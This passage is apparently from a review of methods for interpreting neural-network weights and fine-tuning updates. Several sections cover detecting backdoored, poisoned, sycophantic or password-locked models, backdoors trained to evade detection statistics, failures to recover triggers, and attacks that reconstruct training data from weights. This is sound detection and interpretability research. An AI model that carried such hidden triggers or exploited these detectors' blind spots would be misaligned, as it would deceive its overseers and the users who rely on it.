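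### Using data to divide a matrix into components

Most research since then has taken ordinary models and looked for better pieces than neurons, heads or singular vectors. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide every weight matrix into outer products:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

These subcomponents have the same form as the items of a linear associative memory. Each one reads from the direction $v_c$ and writes to the direction $u_c$. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which SVD does not allow. But infinitely many sums of outer products give the same $W$, so the weights alone do not determine which sum to use.

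Bushnaq and colleagues choose how to split the weights by running the model on text. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), looks for subcomponents of which only a few matter on any given input. A second network learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is for every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then weakens the unimportant ones, runs the altered model and compares its predictions with the original's. It adjusts the subcomponents until the predictions stay close, and penalises solutions that use many subcomponents at once or the same one too often.

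If two subcomponents cancel each other's effects on the output, removing both changes nothing. A test that removes all supposedly unimportant parts together would therefore discard the pair, even though removing either one alone would change the prediction. To avoid this, VPD tries partial removals in many combinations, some random and others chosen by an optimiser that searches for the combination that does the most damage.

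The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and unembedding matrices. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed for, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Many had a recognisable role. For example, one in a query matrix responds to certain forms of verbs like "is", and together with one in a key matrix it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Attention subcomponents typically spanned several heads, which may help explain why tables for single heads are often hard to read.

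The decomposition is far from exact. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents switched on, but 2.94 with only those that the second network rated above zero, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The predictions also stayed close to the original only when the search for damaging combinations was limited. Their divergence from the original predictions (zero if the probabilities are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, so it is unclear what divergence a correct decomposition should have.

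Another way to check a decomposition is to repeat it from a different random start. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites average best-match similarities of 0.48 for the output directions and 0.51 for the input directions in repeated VPD runs on the four-layer model, where 1 would mean identical directions. So even with data to guide the choice, two runs produce only partly matching pieces.

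#### Locating two memorised completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey's own method is closer to retrieving a stored item. It decomposes only the part of a model that handles inputs chosen in advance, splitting that part into small pieces. The rest of each matrix goes into one large remainder, which stays on when the model processes ordinary text, so the small pieces can represent the target part alone.

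The researchers chose the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, the method returned 248 subcomponents, some specific to one prompt. Removing those suppressed the corresponding completion but barely changed predictions on general text (a divergence below 0.01). When the researchers ran the decomposition on the two prompts alone, with no ordinary text, it reproduced both completions equally well, but removing any of its subcomponents disturbed unrelated text.

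They then swapped output directions between subcomponents specific to the two prompts, with one pair in the value matrix of an attention layer and the other in the second feed-forward matrix of the same layer. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", including in natural code, and most other predictions barely changed. The optimisation was not designed to produce this result, and these were the only pairs they tried, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the subcomponents hold the two associations. It also suggests that attention and feed-forward parameters both contribute.

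But the researchers knew both completions before they began, so the method only located content they already knew about. Someone who doesn't know what a model has memorised has no prompt to start from. Vigouroux and Sharkey add that short memorised strings are an easier case than knowledge about the world. If a model stores the same content twice, the decomposition might also find one copy and leave the other in the remainder.

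#### Activations as a guide in larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, rely on activations still more. Their method, ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition), trains one encoder on the residual stream to break each vector into a few features, and every feature switches on exactly one outer product. The output for token $t$ is then

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^{\top}x_t)\,u_c$$

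where $x_t$ is the input to the matrix and $g_{t,c}$ is 1 if feature $c$ is present and 0 otherwise. Training makes $\hat{y}_t$ match the matrix's real output, and makes the features suffice to reconstruct the residual stream. Because the comparison takes place at the matrix itself and not at the end of the model, the method is practical for larger models. On the other hand, no term in its objective requires the outer products to add up to $W$. They have to reproduce only what $W$ does to the activations seen in training.

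Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. To measure how coherent the pieces were, they showed a language model four text examples on which one piece was active and one example from another piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For a feed-forward matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it picked correctly 62% of the time with ASPD and 20% with VPD, the rate expected from guessing. VPD's pieces for this matrix were also largely redundant, with an average overlap of 0.44 between the tokens on which two pieces were active, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. VPD's good results on a small model therefore don't guarantee good results on larger ones, and no published test has yet decomposed all the matrices of a multi-billion-parameter model in this way.

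All three methods produce statements about weights, but none of them reads weights alone.

| Method | What comes from the parameters | What comes from running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Everything in the word lists | Nothing, except in tests of validity |
| VPD | The matrices that the subcomponents must add up to | The importance of each subcomponent, the comparison of predictions, the text examples used for interpretation |
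| Targeted decomposition | The same, with a remainder for each matrix | The same, plus responses to the chosen prompts |
| ASPD | The matrix whose outputs the pieces must reproduce | The features that switch pieces on, and the matrix's inputs and outputs |

### What a weight change reveals

An analyst can also project a weight update into the vocabulary. Dar and colleagues trained the last three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, subtracted the original parameters and projected the differences. The resulting word lists often contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Sometimes the readable words appeared only after reversing the sign of the difference, so an analyst has to check both directions. The pattern held for the attention query, key and value matrices and for feed-forward keys, but not for feed-forward values or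 attention output matrices, which write to the residual stream. An analyst who knew nothing about the training could probably have guessed its subject from these lists, but not the text of any review.

With SVD, an analyst can find the strongest parts of a weight update without examining every neuron. If many training examples push the weights in a similar direction, their outer products add up, and the common part should appear among the strongest singular directions. Changes specific to single examples point in different directions and mostly appear among the weaker ones. SVD is therefore better suited to finding a behaviour trained throughout fine-tuning than a fact mentioned once.

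*Watch the Weights*, a 2025 paper, uses this to detect behaviour that fine-tuning has added. It takes the top singular vectors of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, then runs the fine-tuned model and measures how closely its activations align with them. It treats inputs that produce unusually strong alignment as suspicious. One application is detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a secret trigger is in the prompt. Because detection relies on activations, the method can flag a trigger when someone enters it but doesn't reveal the trigger beforehand.

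Rank-one edits, such as those made by ROME, are easier to recover. Subtracting the weights before an edit from the weights after it isolates the edit exactly. Youssef and colleagues study the case where only the edited model is available. A ROME edit is often strong enough to stand out among the top singular directions of the edited matrix, so removing those directions can restore the earlier answer. To infer what the edit inserted, they train a decoder on other edits whose content they know and apply it to the altered matrix. The decoder doesn't need the prompt used for the edit, but it does need training examples made by the same editing method. It returns only the new object, for example "Paris", and not the complete statement about the Space Needle. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves no single outer product to isolate, and success on ROME edits is little evidence that these methods would work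 on fine-tuned models.

### Predicting what an adapter does

Han and colleagues train W2T on a large collection of LoRA adapters with known labels. It then predicts the labels of new adapters from their weights, without translating directions into words.

The first step puts all adapters into a comparable form. Since different pairs $B$ and $A$ can have the same product, W2T needs a description of the product that doesn't depend on the pair. SVD provides one, but computing it from the full matrix is slow. W2T instead applies a QR decomposition to each thin matrix, which splits it into a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small square matrix:

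$$B = Q_B R_B, \qquad A^{\top} = Q_A R_A, \qquad BA = Q_B\,(R_B R_A^{\top})\,Q_A^{\top}$$

For an adapter of rank 8, the part in brackets is only 8 by 8. It has the same singular values as $BA$, and multiplying its left and right singular vectors by $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ respectively gives those of $BA$. In the researchers' test this took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 for the direct calculation. Reversing the signs of both vectors in a pair leaves their outer product the same, so a fixed rule is used to choose the sign.

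This form is the same for every equivalent pair of factors. It identifies the update but doesn't separate the items stored in the update, because singular vectors are generally mixtures of items. W2T relies on training for any further interpretation. It converts each pair of singular vectors and its strength into a token, combines the tokens with a transformer and passes the result to a simple classifier or regressor.

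In the first test, the classifier had to identify the attributes used to select each adapter's training data. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores an adapter with an attribute higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50%.

| Attributes of the training data | Base model | Best network using raw factors | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial features | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 60.7% | 89.6% |
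| Traits of bird species | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50.4% | 73.7% |
| Emotions expressed in text | Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% | 61.3% |

The common form evidently matters, because when Han and colleagues removed it from W2T, the results on faces fell nearly to the level of the raw-factor networks. The weakest result was on the only language task, where the score was 61.3%. This is above chance but far too low to reliably identify which emotions were in the training text.

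Predicting performance worked much better. W2T predicted the accuracy of adapters trained on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points and a correlation of 0.99 with the true values. The adapters differed in their training settings, so the network may rely on signs of how the training went, such as the size of the update, without representing anything about science. Han and colleagues also used the trained network to search a mixed collection for adapters trained on the same task as a given adapter. It averaged 65.7 out of 100 on a ranking score, while comparing the raw weights gave 35.7. For adapters trained on mathematics problems, however, comparing the raw weights worked better.

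All of these predictions concern attributes, accuracy or similarity. W2T selects from preset labels and cannot identify content outside them. It also works on adapters for a fixed base model, although a version trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 lost little accuracy on those for version 1.5.

A classifier can pick up a signal in the weights that has no effect on the model's output. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with adapters for an image generator, each trained to reproduce one synthetic face. The researchers used 5,734 adapters to fit a linear direction in weight space to each labelled attribute, such as baldness. Adding more and more of the baldness direction to an adapter's weights made the hair in the generated face gradually recede and then disappear, while the rest of the face stayed recognisable, so this direction did affect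 the output. Other attributes were less successful, and the direction for an oval face hardly changed the picture.

Their scores for recognising attributes in held-out adapters may be too high, because the same face can appear in both the training and the test set. The collection has about 65,000 adapters but only 9,256 distinct faces, and the researchers split it by adapter. There is also no equivalent result for facts in text. An attribute such as baldness appears in every picture of a face and is shared by thousands of adapters, whereas most sentences in a document are unique to it.

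### Reconstructing training data from weights

The most ambitious goal is to recover the training examples themselves. The final weights contain only the sum of what all the training steps added, and many different sets of examples could give nearly the same sum. Recovery therefore requires either a strong assumption about how training ended or a set of candidate examples.

Haim and colleagues relied on an assumption in 2022. They studied small networks that sort images into two classes, and used a theoretical result about training such networks until they fit the data almost perfectly. Up to an overall scale, the parameters $\theta$ then approach a weighted sum of gradients,

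$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_{\theta} f(x_i;\theta)$$

where $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its class ($+1$ or $-1$), $f$ the network's output, and $\lambda_i$ a weight that is zero or positive. The attack starts from random images and adjusts them, together with the weights $\lambda_i$, until the right-hand side matches the known parameters. Some of the resulting images are recognisable copies of training images. The method uses no training data and no list of candidates, though it does have to run the network on its trial images to compute the gradients.

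The attack's assumptions make it hard to apply to language models. The theorem holds only after long training, and only for networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Only images close to the boundary between the classes have a $\lambda_i$ above zero, so the others contribute nothing to the equation. The number of unknown pixels must also be small enough for the parameters to determine them, which limits the attack to small training sets. A large language model doesn't reach a near-perfect fit to its training text, and that text consists of discrete tokens, which an optimiser cannot adjust gradually as it does pixels.

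In 2025, Morris and colleagues presented a method for language models that assumes access to the weights before and after fine-tuning and to a large collection of public text. The gradient computed for each document gives the direction in which training on it would move the original model's weights. The method selects documents that together would move those weights towards their fine-tuned values. To test the selection, the researchers train the original model on it and compare the result with the real fine-tuned model.

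This test measures whether the selected text has a similar effect. It can't show that the text was used in training, because two sets of news articles on the same subjects may change a model in much the same way. The method also can't return a document that is missing from the collection. Its output reads like genuine training data even when none of it was used in training, because the method always selects real text.

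## Language models that take another model's weights as input

W2T can only choose from labels that somebody listed in advance. A language model can answer in free text, so researchers have tried giving one the weights of another model and asking what they contain. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) argued for trying this because a network's weights and architecture together fully determine its behaviour. The main obstacle is a shortage of training examples, since nobody has a large collection of models whose contents are completely known. iter.ca's *weight oracles notes* suggest training many models to follow a known flow chart, then training the reader model to recover the flow chart from their weights. The reader models in this section take the weights as data and, with a few exceptions, don't run the model they describe.

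### From an adapter to input vectors

*LoRAcles* also creates its own training examples, but from ordinary web documents. Its published training data covers about 27,600 LoRA adapters, each trained on 1 to 22 documents and paired with a question and a reference answer. Some questions need only the topic as an answer, while others need a list, a yes or no, or specific details. For one adapter trained on two documents about the sea, the question is which organisms and cave features the model would describe at the Angelfish Blue Hole in the Bahamas. The reference answer gives the cave's location, its length of more than 2,100 metres and its maximum depth of 67 metres.

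The version for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, *LoRAcle*, used about 13,400 such adapters, each of rank 16 and trained for 16 steps. The next stage compresses each adapter to its singular directions. For an update $\Delta W = BA$, these come from two products:

$$\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W = A^{\top}(B^{\top}B)A, \qquad \Delta W\,\Delta W^{\top} = B(AA^{\top})B^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of the first product are the update's input directions, and those of the second are its output directions. The eigenvalues are the squares of the directions' strengths. The reader can accept only vectors as wide as its residual stream, which has 2,048 dimensions. The method therefore keeps the input directions for the five matrices that read from the stream (query, key, value and two in the feed-forward part) and the output directions for the two that write to it (attention output and the last feed-forward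 matrix). With 16 directions for each of 7 matrices in 48 layers, every adapter becomes a list of 5,376 vectors.

This Qwen model is a mixture of experts, so each layer has 128 feed-forward networks and sends each token through only eight of them. The method adds up the products for all 128 before extracting the directions. Averaging the experts' updates first would weaken the signal about a hundredfold, because many of the changes cancel out.

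The reader is a copy of the same Qwen model with an adapter of its own, which has about 214 million trainable parameters. Its prompt contains 5,376 question marks as placeholders, followed by the question. After an early layer has processed the prompt, the method adds one direction to the residual stream at each placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\,\hat{v}_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the stream at placeholder $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Training then adjusts the reader's adapter to make the reference answer more probable. The reader's later layers can use the directions from the start only because both come from the same base model.

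The compression scales every direction to length 1, so the only information left about a direction's strength is its place in the ranking. The published code also leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so the reader can't tell from one vector alone whether the update pushes towards a word or away from it. More importantly, the method keeps only one side of each outer product. A linear associative memory stores a fact by pairing a key with a value, but the reader receives separate lists of the directions that the update responds to and the directions that it writes, without showing which ones are paired.

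That may be one reason the reader sometimes attaches a correct event to the wrong name, but nobody has tested this explanation. The model card recommends using the output as a summary of topic and behaviour, not as a source of exact facts.

### How much the right weights help

On the 181 held-out adapters, the reader's loss was 1.80 with the correct adapter's vectors, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's vectors. The reader seems to use the vectors, since the three losses would be about equal if it ignored them, and to need more than vectors that look like an adapter's, since another adapter's vectors did worse than random ones.

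The losses are in natural-logarithm units, so a difference of 0.69 between the right vectors and random ones means that the right vectors roughly doubled the probability of each token in the answer (as a geometric average). This gain is real but moderate, and the figure may slightly overstate it because the reader was not trained with random vectors, which may have disturbed its predictions. A reader trained on the questions alone would be a cleaner baseline.

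The questions contain a good deal of information. One asks what charging technology Korea has developed for electric vehicles, which a language model might answer from general knowledge. In the dataset's preview, all four yes-or-no examples have the answer "Yes". The loss is also a limited measure of factual recall, because the reader predicts each word of the answer after receiving all the correct words before it, and the average counts a common word as much as a name or a depth in metres. A reader could therefore improve its loss considerably by learning only the topic and the usual style of the answers.

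The abstract of *LoRAcles*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes readers for Qwen-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. Performance improved smoothly as the number of training adapters grew to 100,000, though the method may need changes to scale further. *LoRAcles* claims state-of-the-art results on AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours, and some success at describing the triggers of backdoors that respond to a subject rather than a fixed phrase. The readers could also describe some behaviours learned through full fine-tuning rather than LoRA.

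According to the same abstract, the readers hallucinate and find only the most prominent changes, which limits their use to narrow fine-tuning. The compression probably contributes to this limitation too, because the method keeps only the strongest 16 directions for each type of matrix. That is enough to span a rank-16 update to one attention matrix, but the 128 experts' updates can together have as many as 2,048 independent directions.

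### Reading every weight of a very small transformer

A model that reads weight updates needs the base model for comparison. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to remove this need by giving the reader model all of a transformer's weights except its embeddings. The target transformers had one layer and about 2,000 parameters, and classified short token sequences into ten classes. The reader model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, received each matrix row as one input vector, with a label for the matrix it came from.

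They first tested whether the reader could use the numbers at all. Given a matrix $W$ and a vector $h$, it had to find the largest entry of $Wh$. Its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. Without the labels for the matrices, it never improved.

The next task was a complete feed-forward block, which computes

$$h + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h)$$

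where GELU is the nonlinear function. Accuracy stopped at 45% and further training did not raise it. The cause was the $h$ at the start of the formula. A classifier that saw only $h$, with no weights, scored 45.1%, and the reader had learned this shortcut instead of using the matrices. A score of 45% on a ten-class task looks like partial success at reading weights, but here it took no weight reading at all.

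Kabra and colleagues then divided the computation between the reader and ordinary code. For each run of the target, the reader made five passes, each multiplying one weight matrix by one vector, and the code applied the nonlinear functions and combined the results. This system predicted the output of new, trained targets with 99.0% accuracy. So the reader could extract numbers from weights accurately but could not chain the operations by itself. But the result provides little evidence about recovering stored content. The procedure needs an input to the target, so it in effect runs the target by another method, and the researchers acknowledge that code can do the reader's multiplications exactly.

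#### Detecting backdoors

In the second part of the study, Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to answer 17 fixed questions about a target, such as whether it had inactive neurons or how strong its main attention pathway was. The roughly 4,400 training targets included ones with amplified, noisy or deleted weights, but none with a backdoor. The closest to a backdoor were models in which one token pushed the result towards a certain class wherever it appeared. The researchers combined the answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score.

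On backdoors triggered by a token in the first position, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.93, so the reader gave a backdoored model a higher score than a clean one 93% of the time. At the threshold where it caught 94% of the backdoored models, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged models would have one.

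On a mixture of four backdoor types, the AUROC was 0.81. The table compares the reader with the best hand-made statistic, which measures the strength and concentration of the attention value and output matrices.

| Type of backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| The same, trained to look normal to the statistics | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.516 | 0.744 |
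| First position, with much weaker training | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The hand-made statistic is slightly better than the reader on the type of attack it suits, but on the last two types it does little better than guessing, or worse. The reader is more consistent, which matters when the type of attack is unknown. Its answers come from a small fixed vocabulary and describe only unusual weight patterns, so they don't identify the trigger or the class it produces. The ability to simulate a target didn't help much either. A reader that started from the simulator's learned input layers scored 0.73 on the mixture, compared with 0.81 for one that started afresh. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller classifier would do as well as a language model after the same training.

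### General-purpose models and raw numbers

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave the weights of small networks as text to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training in reading weights, and asked what each network did. They used the term "weight-space programming" for reading, repairing and writing weights with a language model in this way.

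*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises tests of whether Astra could tell what a network does from its weights alone. Astra named the game that each of four networks played and the shape that each of three image generators drew. Given three character-level language models without their embeddings, it identified the language correctly in all six attempts and found exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text. But most tests had between one and four attempts, and the post reporting them gave no grading rules.

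Replications soon added more runs and controls. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave the same game networks to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, three times each. Both models named the right game in all 12 runs. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, a control from the original study, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depended on the weights. Kundu trained new networks and tested Opus 5.5 on them. The model correctly identified all ten untrained networks and named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts, but never recognised Ms. Pac-Man.

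Goworek and colleagues also found a case in which language models recovered everything a network did. Astra had built a network to play Breakout, setting its weights directly and making 815 of the 20,486 nonzero. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated it into a Python program, using code to analyse the weights but not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network was easy to translate because Astra had designed it as a set of explicit rules, with units that act as on-off switches. A network trained by reinforcement learning has small values for nearly all its weights and contains no such rules to copy.

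### Structure from the weights, names from memory

Much of the answer was visible in the first layer of Takehi and colleagues' game networks. Each input represented one kind of object, such as the player or an obstacle, on one square of a 10-by-10 board, and the prompt described what each input represented. If an object never appears on a square, training never changes the weights for that input, so the sizes of the first-layer weights map where each object occurs. Goworek and colleagues plotted these maps, and a person could easily recognise the paddle in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man.

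To find out whether Astra read more than this map, they trained networks on three games outside the original study. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movements almost exactly, but never identified the ship as the source of the bullets and called the game Frogger each time. It recovered the positions of objects well but their interactions poorly.

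Kundu's Atari networks took the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input, so there was no board to map. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the bytes with the largest weights. It interpreted them by recalling published descriptions, such as that byte 99 in Breakout holds the ball's horizontal position. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but recalled no description that fitted them.

The difference between recovering structure and recovering meaning was greatest in Kundu's three character-level language models, trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters and English. Opus 5.5 received the weights without the embeddings but could use code to multiply the matrices. In all 15 runs, its list of copying heads included the one Kundu had identified by running the complete model, because copying depends on how the matrices of different heads fit together, whatever the characters are.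 When asked which language the model was trained on, Opus 5.5 answered "English" in all 15 runs. Without the embeddings, nothing in the remaining weights links a direction to a character, so Opus 5.5 guessed the most likely language.

#### Permuting the labels

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, devised a more direct test of where the names come from. The test used a network of about 127,000 parameters trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. The last layer computes the class scores $z = Wh + b$, so multiplying by a permutation matrix $P$ renumbers the classes:

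$$Pz = (PW)h + Pb$$

The network still sorts images just as accurately, but the vehicles are now at outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7.

The label-permutation control is useful because it changes only which output has which meaning, whereas shuffling the weights also destroys their structure. In this control, Opus 5.5 received the weights as text, with no tools and no names for the dataset or classes. It correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, so it had read the new numbers. It then claimed that the groups matched the standard order of CIFAR-10, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it took automobile and truck for deer and horse. When the weights were shuffled instead, Opus 5.5 still gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, at 45% confidence.

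Opus 5.5 made the same kind of error on other networks in the audit. One network classified satellite images into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Opus 5.5 found a feature that responds to green and correctly linked it to output 4, the output for trees. But it mistook the network for an animal classifier and labeled the output "frog".

Opus 5.5 was much better at calculations that need no names. Batch normalisation, an operation in these networks, stores a running variance that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each training step. After three steps, $0.9^3 = 0.729$ of the starting value is left. Opus 5.5 noticed values close to this in some networks and correctly inferred that they had trained for about three steps.

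The audit has limits, most of which Ahmed states. It tested Opus 5.5 and not Astra, and only on small image classifiers, so it does not refute Takehi and colleagues' results. The permutation test was run only once, and its prompt invited an answer naming a well-known dataset. Working through 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The weights also contain no class names, so the only way to tell a truck from a horse is to follow image features through every layer. Opus 5.5 reported that it had looked closely at the first and last layers and only sampled the middle. The prompt's format doesn't fully explain Opus 5.5's answers either, because with identical wording and dimensions it described one network as classifying photographs and another as classifying grey handwritten strokes. Both descriptions were correct, although it mistook the handwritten Japanese characters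 for digits.

### Larger models and hidden behaviour

Network size limits this approach more than it limits readers that receive compressed vectors. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Astra could still name games from networks of about 17,000 weights, so the limit depends on how much of the network the model must read to answer a question. In Oksanen's own work, two language models correctly described how the weights of a 253-parameter network steered a tractor. The prompt gave them the tractor's equations and the meaning of every input.

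In Kundu's most compact format, each weight took about 2.6 tokens. At that rate, a language model with 190 million parameters would take about 500 million tokens, so a reader can only sample its weights or use code to summarise them.

In their only test of hidden behaviour in complete language models, Takehi and colleagues used pairs of fine-tuned versions of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model. One model in each pair was sycophantic: it agreed with users even when they were wrong. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic model from the weights. When Astra could write prompts and inspect the resulting attention patterns, it identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs. Attention patterns are activations, so this required running the models.

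Kundu got a different result with new pairs fine-tuned from the same model. Opus 5.5 picked out the sycophantic model from the weights in all six runs, which would happen by chance once in 64 times. It had Python, the vocabulary and the embedding matrix, so it could translate directions in the weights into words. The two studies used different readers and different fine-tuned models, so they don't show which of these changed the result. In both studies, the reader also knew which behaviour to look for and had only two models to choose from.

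Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of language models with 190 million parameters each, and let it open the weight files but not run code. One model in each pair had been poisoned so that a secret keyword made it write gibberish. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison was present throughout training, and in seven of ten when it was present only at the end. Guessing would get at least seven right 17% of the time. In the first case, Astra noticed that certain very rare tokens had trained embeddings in one model and untrained embeddings in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, although they probably came from the gibberish. In the second case, it usually concluded, wrongly, that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early.

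They also gave Astra pairs of adapters, one harmless and one that made a model lie or run a scam. It chose the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 trials, which is better than guessing, but the trials reused only four adapters and it never identified what the malicious ones did. It was right in 30 of 64 trials with adapters that contained a backdoor, and it never found the keyword or the behaviour it triggered. *LoRAcles* reports some success at describing triggers, but its readers had trained on thousands of labelled adapters for the same base model.

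## Language models that describe a weight change while running it

*LoRAcles* converts an adapter into a list of vectors for a language model to read. In another design, researchers skip this conversion, add the weight update to a language model and ask the model what has changed. The answer comes from the activations that the update causes while the model processes the question, so this method does not read from weights alone.

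Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced this design as Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They train a single LoRA adapter $A$ to work with any model fine-tuned from the same base model $M$. All the changes are additions, so their order doesn't matter:

$$(M + A) + \Delta = (M + \Delta) + A$$

The method can be described as a reader model $M + A$ receiving an update $\Delta$, or as a fine-tuned model $M + \Delta$ receiving an adapter $A$ and describing itself. Both descriptions refer to the same computation, though later papers usually call the method introspection.

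Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, write out what happens in one layer. If $x$ is the layer's input, $W$ the base weights, $\Delta W$ the update and $B'A'$ the reader's adapter, the output is

$$h = Wx + \Delta W x + B'A'x$$

The reader's adapter takes only $x$ as input, so it has no access to $\Delta W$. It can respond to the update's output, $\Delta W x$, only in later layers, where that output has become part of $x$. If the update works like a linear associative memory, a stored value appears in the output only to the extent that the question and the reader's adapter together produce an $x$ that overlaps with that value's key.

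### One adapter for thousands of fine-tuned models

To train the adapter, Goel and colleagues need fine-tuned models $M_i$ whose contents they know, each with a question $q_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$. They keep every $M_i$ frozen and adjust only $A$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\,(y_i \mid q_i;\; M_i + A)$$

The first test used 4,760 rank-1 weight updates, each with a hidden topic such as the NBA. For each topic, a language model posing as a fan answered 270 questions with frequent references to the topic. Fine-tuning taught the updated model to answer this way only when the prompt began with a "SEP code" containing three particular digits. For other prompts, it penalised any departure from the base model's behaviour. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of the updates, asking the same question about the topic each time, and tested it on the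 remaining 100.

In the second test, each update came from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to supply the headline. No story contained the headline as a sentence. There were 8,760 updates for training and 100 for testing.

A language model graded the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). In the comparisons without an adapter, another language model guessed the topic or headline from the fine-tuned model's output.

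| Method | Topic, Qwen3-4B | Topic, Gemma3-4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twenty questions, no adapter | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Cue used in fine-tuning, no adapter | 4.73 | 4.62 | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Adapter trained on the same task | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Adapter trained on the other task | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

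The question was the same for all 100 test updates but the answers differed, so the question can't account for the high scores. The third row shows that the content was also easy to get from the model's ordinary output, given the right cue. For topics, the cue was the secret trigger placed in front of twenty questions. For headlines, it was the same request for a short news story that the researchers had used in every fine-tuning example.

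The grading allows for errors of detail. A headline about a championship dragon boat race in Vancouver scored 5 although the adapter's version mentioned a crowd of over 10,000, which isn't in the original. Another answer scored 3 for reporting that officials had delayed road repairs, when they had taken money from a library to pay for the repairs.

An adapter trained on topics was useless for headlines, and vice versa. Within one task, DIT was more robust. It still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, and it worked on LoRA updates of much higher rank. On full-parameter updates, the score stayed at 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.

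DIT also failed to recover the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three digits instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest, partly as speculation, that finding a trigger is like working out a hash function's input from its output. By their account, finding the topic is easier because it requires only setting off some version of the behaviour. In terms of the linear memory, the trigger is part of the key and the topic is part of the value, and running an update returns values.

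### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to improve transfer between kinds of behaviour with larger models and more varied training data. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, most of them from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Some models had a harmless quirk, such as mentioning tidal pools, or a behaviour tied to a trigger. Others followed a crude rule when making decisions, played a harmful role, or gave wrong answers unless the prompt contained a password.

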